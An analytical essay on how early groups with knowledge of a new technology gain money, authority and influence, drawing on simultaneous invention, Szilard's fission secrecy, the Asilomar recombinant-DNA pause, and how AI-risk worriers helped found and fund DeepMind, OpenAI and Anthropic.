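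Experts also influence one another. Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) cites a study of American psychologists in which the most productive ones were especially likely to care what leading psychologists elsewhere thought, rather than what their local colleagues thought. A few respected people can therefore influence research at institutions where they have no formal power.

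An adviser gains authority when others find out that she was right early, whereas a land speculator needs secrecy. Until events prove an adviser right, an official has little to go on except reputation, and the wrong person may have it. In 1895 Francis Jenkins built the film projector that became the basis of the cinema industry. According to Lemley, Jenkins's financial backer stole the prototype and sold it to a theatre chain, which marketed it under Edison's name because Edison was already famous.

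### When others are about to have the same idea

These advantages shrink if other people will soon understand the technology too. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Their examples, some of which *Simultaneous Invention* quotes, include four discoveries of sunspots in 1611 and four formulations of the law of conservation of energy in 1847. They concluded that once the knowledge an invention needs is in place, someone will inevitably make it.

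Merton went further in a 1961 paper. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he suggested that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who died with many of his discoveries still unknown. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently, so his silence could only delay them.

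Lemley gives several reasons for this pattern. Inventors draw on the same published knowledge, and most inventions are a small step beyond the last one. A change in prices can also make the same step worthwhile for everyone at once. If batteries became much cheaper, for example, many inventors would start making portable versions of devices that used to need a plug.

Whitney had competition too. In 1793 his business partner warned him that two other inventors were making progress, and by January 1794 mechanics in Augusta, Georgia, were reportedly making gins with teeth like his. Some of them may have copied him, but either way he had only months to buy land.

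IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), by John Howells and Ron Katznelson, argues that Lemley has his facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. Lemley stood by his account in *Lemley Responds* (2011). The critique does not list the telephone among its cases.

A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* therefore looks at studies of whole fields. In structural biology, two or more teams independently worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 percent of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that others published first on about 2.5 percent of projects. Clancy also estimates that later inventors reinvent at most about 8 percent of patented inventions within a decade, though this figure could be too high or too low.

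Clancy uses these results to ask what would happen if someone dropped an idea. Suppose the chance that another person publishes it is 3 percent a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then:

0.97^20 = 54 percent

By this calculation, one person could delay or speed up a typical idea by decades. But Clancy finds that independent discovery is more common for ideas that people expect to be important, because more people look for them. If 20 teams each have a 3 percent chance of success every year, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one succeeds in the first year.

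Merton also argued in his 1963 paper that a discovery is inevitable only if enough capable people are working on the problem, and nobody knows how many are enough. If funders support only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may take much longer. An early group therefore has the most influence over timing while few others think the problem is worth solving.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested Merton's view on more than 40 million journal articles. It counted articles as multiple discoveries if later researchers cited them in place of the same earlier article, and found that breakthroughs usually came in groups, as Merton had argued. But two articles can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, so this finding does not show that either team would have done the other's work.

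The direction of research seems to depend more on who is doing it. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides largely stopped reading each other's work. Clancy reports that the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent, and the topics of their research moved further apart each year until the war ended. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that no one he asked in America could solve. After the Cold War, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems.

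Simultaneous invention weakens ownership most, because a rival may get the patent or sell a similar product. It also shortens the time for profitable trading. It weakens authority less, since half a dozen people with the same idea are still a small group for officials to consult. It weakens influence over direction only if the other inventors would have made the same choices.

Leaks hurt traders most, because their profit depends on other people's ignorance. They also hurt a company that relies on a secret process, but a patent remains valid after everyone has read it. A group that wants to influence the technology's direction has to share what it knows, because nobody can adopt a standard they have not heard of. Publicity adds to experts' authority at first, but they stand out less as more people learn the subject.

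A group can reveal what it knows by trading or building. In Hirshleifer's model, one person's purchases are too small to change prices. But if the merchant tried to buy 50,000 acres instead of 500, landowners would wonder why and ask for a higher price. Competitors learn even more from a working machine, because it proves that the idea works and they can take it apart. Either way, the group profits less from trading and ownership. The machine may add to its inventors' authority, but it also attracts newcomers with their own ideas about which direction to take.

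Secrecy can slow this process. Merton notes that scientists often hide their early work because they fear someone else will publish first. But a group that stays silent to protect its investments or invention gives up much of its influence over standards and policy in the meantime. It can try to get both profit and influence by investing first and speaking afterwards, though officials may then doubt its motives.

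### Speeding up and holding back

A group that can influence the direction a technology takes can't necessarily influence when it arrives. A few engineers might persuade every maker of household robots to add an emergency stop button without changing when the robots go on sale. Another group might publish a training method that lets the robots go on sale a year earlier without changing their design.

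Speeding a technology up is usually easier than holding it back. Suppose four teams are on course to finish the first household robot in 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2033. If the fastest team works harder, it may finish in 2028, two years early, without anyone else's agreement. If it gives up instead, the robot still arrives in 2031. A delay until 2033 requires three teams to stop. The fastest team can also publish its methods, which may speed up all the others, and it cannot take them back.

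Holding back also becomes harder as the number of teams grows. If ten teams each have a 90 percent chance of holding back for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is:

0.9^10 = 35 percent

If each team decides independently, the chance that they all hold back for two years is only 12 percent. Real teams do not decide independently. An agreement or a law can make all of them more likely to hold back, and one team's decision to go ahead gives the others a reason to follow.

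Publishing does not always speed up progress. Merton describes discoveries that went unnoticed until someone else made them again, and he thought independent repetition made other scientists more likely to notice a discovery. A little-known researcher may therefore need help from people with more authority before her work changes anything.

One patent owner can sometimes hold back a whole industry. Lemley writes that the Wright brothers' patent lawsuits delayed better aircraft by more than a decade, though Howells and Katznelson dispute this. Watt's steam engine patent, by contrast, may even have hastened better engines. It pushed rivals' research toward designs it did not cover, and one of these finally made steam engines practical.

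A very small field is the other exception. If only three people know how to build something dangerous, they might agree to keep it secret, and Merton's condition suggests that their silence could matter for years. But they would have to decide before anyone had seen the technology do harm, and a fourth person could work out how to build it soon afterward.

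## Two early groups: nuclear physicists and geneticists

Early in 1939, only a few physicists were able to test whether uranium could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade them to keep the answer secret. In 1974, a small committee of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some genetic engineering experiments until they could judge the danger. Both groups understood a technology before most people did and tried to influence how it developed.

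### Szilard's five-year lead

In the spring of 1933, Szilard took an almost empty train from Berlin to Vienna. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis stopped it at the border and interrogated everyone. He concluded, as he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), that to succeed "you just have to be one day earlier than most people".

That September, in London, Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the large-scale release of atomic energy as moonshine. While crossing a street, Szilard thought of a way it might work. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter an atom's nucleus without being pushed away. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the four could release eight. After 80 doublings, there would be about a million billion billion neutrons.

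Szilard did not know which element would do this. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Nobody knew about fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, until the end of 1938. The physicists he approached were unenthusiastic, and one told him he might have better luck with such fantastic ideas in Russia.

In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he later said that he assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it from becoming public. It stayed secret until 1949. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, by Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gives a different explanation. He thinks Szilard used the secret patent to make military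 officials examine the idea, in the hope that they would pay for research. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's case study of Szilard, leaves his motive open and concludes that the patent achieved neither aim.

The case study credits Szilard with several important predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". Szilard's patent relied on a reaction that nobody had observed, and parts of it on particles made of several neutrons stuck together, so Wellerstein thinks officials had good reason to ignore it in 1934. But he also thinks Szilard's years of work prepared him to see what fission meant as soon as he heard of it.

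In December 1938 Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. He learned of fission a few weeks later and cancelled the request by telegram. He then spent about a week in bed with a fever, and in that time Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, had the same idea and mentioned it at a meeting in Washington. Szilard's lead of more than five years shrank to days once people could use the idea.

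### The attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard then set out to learn whether fission releases neutrons. He borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and set up an experiment at Columbia with the physicist Walter Zinn. They saw the neutrons on 3 March 1939, after a single afternoon's work. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a page from the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, notes that Fermi's team in the same building and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris confirmed the result that month.

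Szilard had already written to Joliot-Curie on 2 February, asking that nobody publish if the neutrons were detected. He sent Fermi a similar message through their colleague Isidor Rabi, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Fermi thought there was only a remote chance of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

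Fermi nevertheless went along with the majority. The Columbia teams sent their papers to a journal and asked it to delay publication. According to Wellerstein, Szilard also persuaded British and Danish scientists to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie refused and published in March. Szilard still wanted the Americans to hold back. He argued that they could read the French results while the French could not read theirs, so Joliot-Curie would eventually have to cooperate.

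The head of Columbia's physics department decided to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the experiments and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told that physicist about them and sworn him to secrecy.

Joliot-Curie's refusal was not unusual for the time. Physics Today (1976) explains that the British physicists Szilard had approached earlier found scientific secrecy alien and suspected he wanted patents to make money. Szilard's plan needed everyone's agreement, so one refusal was enough to defeat it, as often happens when a group tries to hold a technology back.

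According to MIRI's summary, Joliot-Curie's paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. This makes the refusal look very harmful, but silence might not have lasted long. Three teams found the neutrons in the same month, and a German team could have done so too. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, also found that it was common knowledge in 1939 that fission had brought a powerful bomb closer. Most nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did. Szilard was unusual in treating the possibility as urgent. Secrecy about the neutrons could have delayed the spread of that urgency, but it could not have hidden fission itself.

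A second attempt at secrecy went better. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today) reports that physicists' censorship of their own work did not become fairly complete until more than a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, which determined whether it could be used in a reactor. Szilard suggested withholding the figure and Fermi lost his temper, but the head of department sided with Szilard. After the discovery of plutonium that December, Glenn Seaborg's group in California submitted two letters about it to a journal. Inference (2021) reports that the letters did not appear until after the war.

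### Did secrecy slow the German programme?

Of the results the physicists kept secret, Fermi's measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs is the most likely to have mattered. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and graphite works only if it is very pure. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that still contained impurities and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German researchers relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. If Fermi had published his figure, they might have noticed the mistake.

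But the figure might not have changed their choice. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities as the problem, but the army still preferred heavy water, partly because purifying graphite was expensive. The timing also makes a large effect less likely. Germany could perhaps have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a large, coordinated project by about the middle of 1940, before Bothe's measurement, but it never began one.

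MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. It adds that this may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. In 1939 Szilard could not know that Germany would make so little progress, so secrecy could have been a sensible precaution even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

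Szilard's campaign for secrecy also had an effect he did not plan. It made other physicists think about weapons and led them to review papers for security before publication. The government took over this review system in 1940, and by 1943 the army had turned it into military secrecy. Its builders expected it to be temporary, but much of the secrecy outlived the war. Wellerstein considers the censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, ahead of the famous letter to the president.

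### What the letter to Roosevelt changed

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that uranium and graphite together might sustain a chain reaction. He worried that Belgium would sell Germany uranium from the Congo, and he remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen. Einstein had not heard of such a chain reaction before Szilard's visit but quickly understood the idea. The economist Alexander Sachs then advised Szilard to go directly to President Franklin Roosevelt. Szilard drafted a letter, Einstein signed it, and Sachs delivered it in October.

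Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met on 21 October. The army's representative told the physicists that it usually takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale wins wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had come with Szilard, replied that if so, the army's budget could perhaps be cut. The officer then agreed to the $2,000 the physicists wanted for graphite.

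The committee eventually promised $6,000, which did not arrive until the spring of 1940. Szilard later wrote that nobody in the United States did a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and that spring. In February 1940, after a year of arguing for secrecy, he tried to put pressure on the government by threatening to publish. He sent a journal a paper explaining how to set up a chain reaction with graphite, asked it to delay publication, and had Einstein warn that the paper would appear unless the government acted. The threat led the committee to meet again and ask him to keep the paper back.

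The new interest did not last. In June the committee's chairman dissolved a group of technical advisers that included Szilard and Fermi, because they were not American citizens and Congress might object if the money was wasted. According to Szilard, this stopped the work for six months. Columbia then received a $40,000 contract, and Szilard went on its payroll in November.

Popular histories often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein told Grace that the real turning point was a 1941 British report, which concluded that the United States might be able to build a bomb without great difficulty. The American committee's chairman did not pass it on. A visitor from Britain came to find out what had happened to it and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Bush took control of the work, and by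 late 1942 it had become a project to produce bombs.

Wellerstein doubts that the bomb's date would have changed much without Szilard's letter, because the navy or Bush's organisation would probably have set up a similar committee. He calls this speculative, and acknowledges that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have done other war work. MIRI also finds that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. On this evidence, the letter alerted Roosevelt but did little or nothing to speed up the bomb.

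Small groups still had some influence over the bomb. The British work grew out of a 1940 memorandum by two other refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium-235. Their calculation gave officials a reason to think that a bomb was possible during the war, which Szilard had been unable to do in 1939. Building the bomb also required someone like Bush, who had the authority to expand laboratory research into an industrial program.

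### The geneticists' pause

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer. The next step was to put this recombinant DNA into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might spread. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted colleagues and gave up the experiment.

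The following year Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the meeting where he spoke were excited, then worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause in some kinds of experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone appears to have observed the pause, although some disagreed with it and nobody enforced it.

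These scientists had far less lead time than Szilard had in 1933. Grace found no sign that anyone had predicted the new technique years earlier, and the experiments that worried the scientists were ready to start. They knew the technique better than anyone, but judging its dangers also required knowledge of how diseases spread, which most of them probably lacked. Berg and others noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe while worrying about other people's.

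The pause gave them time to organise a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what scientists and their institutions might owe if the research hurt someone. This frightened many of the scientists and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. They ended the pause, set four levels of precaution, stricter for riskier experiments, and asked scientists to put off a few that seemed too dangerous at any level.

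The precautions were physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which used bacteria too weak to survive outside it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biological research, issued detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory for the most dangerous work. The feared new diseases did not appear, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. By 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on recombinant DNA research.

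It is unclear whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than the scientists had believed. Grace also points out that the value of containment depends on what escapes. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the risk. They would prevent half the illness if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. Asilomar did improve general laboratory safety, when many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes.

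### Genentech and the Cohen-Boyer patents

Boyer had developed his technique with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. Both men signed the 1974 call for a pause, and that November, while the pause was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. It received the first of three patents in 1980. Stanford and the University of California offered licences to any company that would pay, so the patents gave them little control over what others did with the method. The licences had earned them about $255 million from more than 400 companies by the time the patents expired in 1997.

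In April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer and a young investor named Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make medicines with the method. In 1978, Genentech and its academic partners announced that they had produced human insulin in bacteria. When the company went public in October 1980, its share price more than doubled within the first hour. Boyer's early knowledge gave him a share in a valuable company, whereas Szilard had given his patent to the Admiralty without payment.

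In the race to make insulin, the guidelines slowed some teams more than others and helped those whose methods avoided the strictest requirements. A Harvard team that wanted to use natural human DNA needed a P4 laboratory and had to go to a British military research site in 1978, where its experiment failed. Genentech and its partners used genes that chemists had built from scratch, which faced much looser rules. The guidelines may have delayed the Harvard team considerably while hardly delaying the first human insulin.

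### Did Asilomar speed up genetic engineering?

The pause and the guidelines clearly delayed some experiments. But if the scientists had not regulated themselves, Congress might have passed a stricter law and delayed the field for longer. The net effect is roughly:

speed-up = (reduction in the chance of a strict law × delay from that law) − delay from Asilomar

Suppose the pause and guidelines delayed the field by one year, and a strict law would have delayed it by five. Asilomar then sped up genetic engineering if it lowered the chance of such a law by more than 20 percentage points. If the law would have delayed the field by only two years, the reduction would have to exceed 50 points. Nobody has measured either delay or how much Asilomar changed the chance of a strict law.

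There is reasonable evidence that the scientists were trying to avert a law. Participants and critics both said that many of those at Asilomar wanted to avoid outside regulation. Berg thought the scientists' openness about the dangers won them public trust. Congress later considered federal legislation but passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did ban the research for a time, then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists, so outside control was a real possibility. The guidelines were also easier to change than a law, so the NIH could relax them quickly when the danger failed to appear.

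The evidence that Asilomar prevented a law is weaker. Cambridge and Congress acted after the conference, and the scientists' own warnings had helped make the subject a public controversy. A quieter approach might have produced less demand for regulation, though it might also have led to a worse reaction if outsiders had discovered the risks themselves. Berg also told Grace that people lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products. If he is right, companies such as Genentech deserve some of the credit Asilomar gets.

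Asilomar seems more likely to have had a small effect on the overall speed of genetic engineering than to have delayed it by many years, and the evidence does not settle whether it sped the field up or slowed it down. The pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, and Genentech had human insulin within four years of the 1974 call for the pause. Those who see Asilomar mainly as a delay can point out that the pause stopped promising work and that the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the call but soon changed his mind. He, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the conference statement.

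### Who made the decisions?

Critics of Asilomar also objected that scientists had kept control of a decision that affected everyone. The people who understood the research best also had the most to gain from continuing it. The conference included few experts in public health or the environment, and the organisers deliberately left out biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and misuse.

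The organisers also had a good deal of power over the other scientists. They planned to issue the statement in their own name because they expected no agreement, and they held a vote only when participants insisted. The vote was overwhelmingly in favour, but the organisers edited the text afterwards, and some participants disliked the edited version. The organisers also declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. Henry Bourne, who wrote a book about the period, drew on claims by Cohen and Boyer to suggest that some scientists had been afraid to vote as they really thought.

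Berg and David Baltimore, another of the organisers, replied that the conference worked because it kept to scientific questions. Berg also thought the presence of many journalists kept it from looking like a secret meeting. Their defence explains how the scientists agreed, but it does not answer Krimsky's complaint, because agreement is easier when the people most likely to object are absent. Self-interest sometimes favoured caution, however. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but they followed them more strictly than most universities did, because they had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble.

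### What two cases can show

The physicists and the geneticists both had more success with their immediate aims than with their larger ones. Szilard got a letter to the president, and Berg's committee got a worldwide pause, but other people were already changing what would happen next: the British scientists and Bush in the first case, and companies and investors in the second. Both groups also helped create institutions that lasted much longer than the emergency they had in mind. Nuclear secrecy continued after the war, and the NIH still had guidelines for recombinant DNA four decades after Asilomar.

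The geneticists' attempt at restraint held while the physicists' collapsed, and several differences could explain why. The geneticists asked for a short pause in some experiments, while Szilard wanted silence for as long as Germany remained a danger. He also had to persuade rival teams in several countries just as they were making the most exciting discovery in their field. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

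Two cases also cannot show how often such efforts succeed. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, listed Szilard's patent among cases of early action against a predicted danger. People remember that patent because fission later made it look prophetic. A physicist who patented an equally speculative weapon in 1934 and never found the reaction it needed would probably not be on anyone's list. Even two cases chosen at random would reveal little, because if only one in three such efforts succeeded, both would still be successes 11 percent of the time.

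Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can warn of dangers but is not a map. Estimating a success rate would require a list of early warnings that someone drew up before knowing which would come true. Historians could start with the other weapons patents that inventors secretly assigned to the British government in the 1930s, and count how many described something that worked and how many of those changed what the government did.

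## How people worried about AI came to found and fund its leading companies

In a letter he signed in 1939, Einstein warned Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb and also told him that such a bomb was possible. Similarly, anyone who argues that a machine could escape human control and kill everyone is also arguing that it would be immensely powerful. Some listeners will try to prevent the disaster, but others will want to build the machine first, work for a company building it, or own part of one.

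Suppose a start-up asks an investor for $2 million. His share will be worth $100 million if the company succeeds, but he puts the chance at 1 percent. The expected return is $1 million, so he refuses. Then he reads an essay arguing that machines will overtake people within decades and might destroy them. He now thinks the company has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and that one success in ten would end in a catastrophe that makes his shares worthless:

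expected return = 5% × 90% × $100 million = $4.5 million

The investor puts his money in because his belief in the technology's power raises his expected return by $4 million, while his belief in its danger lowers it by only $500,000. The danger lowers it so little because he counts only his own money and ignores other people's losses. In this way, an essay meant to frighten people can bring a small field attention, then recruits, then money.

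### DeepMind's first backer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first wanted to build AGI himself. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a syndicated *New York Times* profile, describes how he came to think a safe version would be very difficult or even impossible to build. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute early funding, according to the New Statesman (2025). In 2006 Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on machines more intelligent than people.

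Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and took its dangers seriously. Hassabis spoke at the summit that year, and a DeepMind reading list (2019) gives his talk's title as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house and talked to him about how bishops and knights in chess have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

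It is unclear how much the introduction mattered. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that Yudkowsky "played a role" in it. Hassabis said he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, so he might have reached him some other way. But few investors in 2010 would have listened to a company that had no product and wanted to build AGI, and the summit brought together people who would.

Fear played a more direct part in Elon Musk's decision to invest in DeepMind. Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested to be closer to the technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also paid for research on the dangers of AI, invested through his fund in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent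 of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

### OpenAI's reasons, in public and in private

OpenAI said when it launched as a nonprofit in December 2015 that it wanted to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money for investors. It also said that human-level AI could do enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly.

Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show another motive, which was to keep Google from developing AI first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an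 "AGI dictatorship", and so objected to a structure for OpenAI that would have let Musk become a dictator instead.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a similar account, reported by Windows Central. He says Hassabis meant to reach AGI first and then use the lead to make it safe. Musk, Altman and Sutskever did not trust him with that much power, so they started a competitor. Hassabis's plan needed a long lead, and people who shared his worries shortened it by competing with him.

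The ambition also helped OpenAI recruit. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman recalls that the pitch was "just come build AGI", which he says was so heretical that it put off 99 percent of people and left the most talented and original. He also says that people were afraid to talk to him about AGI in 2014. Fortune (2025) describes how he "stalked" Sutskever, a leading researcher, at a conference. Altman may exaggerate how few people shared his ambition, since in 2014 Google bought a company that openly wanted to build AGI.

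The safety movement gave OpenAI money as well as ideas. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

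OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the second figure includes the grant, Open Philanthropy provided roughly a fifth of the total. The grant could have made a difference in 2017, but it mattered much less by 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit and, as Fortune (2023) recounts, received $1 billion from Microsoft. Musk had left the board by then, after the others turned down his offer to run the organisation.

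### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested Altman and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman believed AGI would be safest if it came soon and developed gradually, so he thought Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding it up.

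Some evidence supports the first two reasons. The journalist who profiled Yudkowsky regularly meets employees of top AI companies who say their choice of career was inspired by Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story, which he wrote to teach careful reasoning. According to several accounts, he also helped DeepMind meet Thiel. The evidence that he influenced the decision to start OpenAI is mainly Altman's word, and Altman's email to Musk in May 2015 gave a different reason, Google's lead. All this evidence falls far short of supporting the claim "more than anyone else". The researchers who invented the methods and the companies that paid for the computers have at least as good a case.

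Yudkowsky considers the outcome a disaster. Before Altman's remark, he had written that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by ending an early spirit of cooperation, and he blamed Musk. In the profile he calls the people building AI "crazed mad scientists" and says the law should shut down every AI company. He thinks OpenAI's management is worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees are better, but that this makes no difference. It is less clear whether he accepts his own share of the responsibility. One forum commenter claims he has admitted that, by his own standards, he made the situation worse, while another remembers only the complaint about Musk.

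### Anthropic's break with OpenAI

Anthropic's seven founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* reports that they had disagreed with OpenAI's executives over how AI should be built. According to the subheading of a *New York Times* article on the period, reposted in ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), the people most afraid of AI's risks decided that they should build it, and distrust between them then fuelled the competition.

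Many of the first investors had the same worries. Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round the following year. At the time, he was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

Anthropic's founders had links to that movement long before they started the company. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that when Dario Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. According to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), Amodei was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away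 at least a tenth of their income. At least 50 of Anthropic's current and former employees have made the same promise.

Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts the total raised since its founding at $141.1 billion, so the early backers supplied about half a percent of it. But they invested before Anthropic had a product to sell, when investors who didn't already believe in powerful AI had little reason to take the risk.

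### What early belief paid

DeepMind's first investors made modest sums by later standards. Press reports based on unnamed sources put the price Google paid for the company at $400 million to $650 million. At those prices, Tallinn's 1 percent stake would have been worth $4 million to $6.5 million.

Anthropic has made its founders and early investors far richer. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

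Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and trading began on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The table adds earlier valuations from Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. "Fully diluted" values include shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

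| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | CNBC, relayed by Business Standard |
| Late 2025 | About $350 billion | CNBC, relayed by Business Standard |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Anthropic's own estimate, in Business Today |
| November 2026, at the offer price of $83 | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted | The Tech Portal |
| November 2026, at the first trade of $111.50 | About $2 trillion, fully diluted | Moran |

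Before the sale, newspapers predicted a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, citing unnamed sources. The November figures are based on actual prices.

Each founder for whom Mint gives a figure held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, a pledge KSL values at $112 billion for all seven. That would leave each with about $4 billion. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that the pledges are not binding and reports that each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering. They probably did, because Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* says that existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares, almost exactly the number the seven had planned to sell. The founders may have to wait up to a year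 to sell more.

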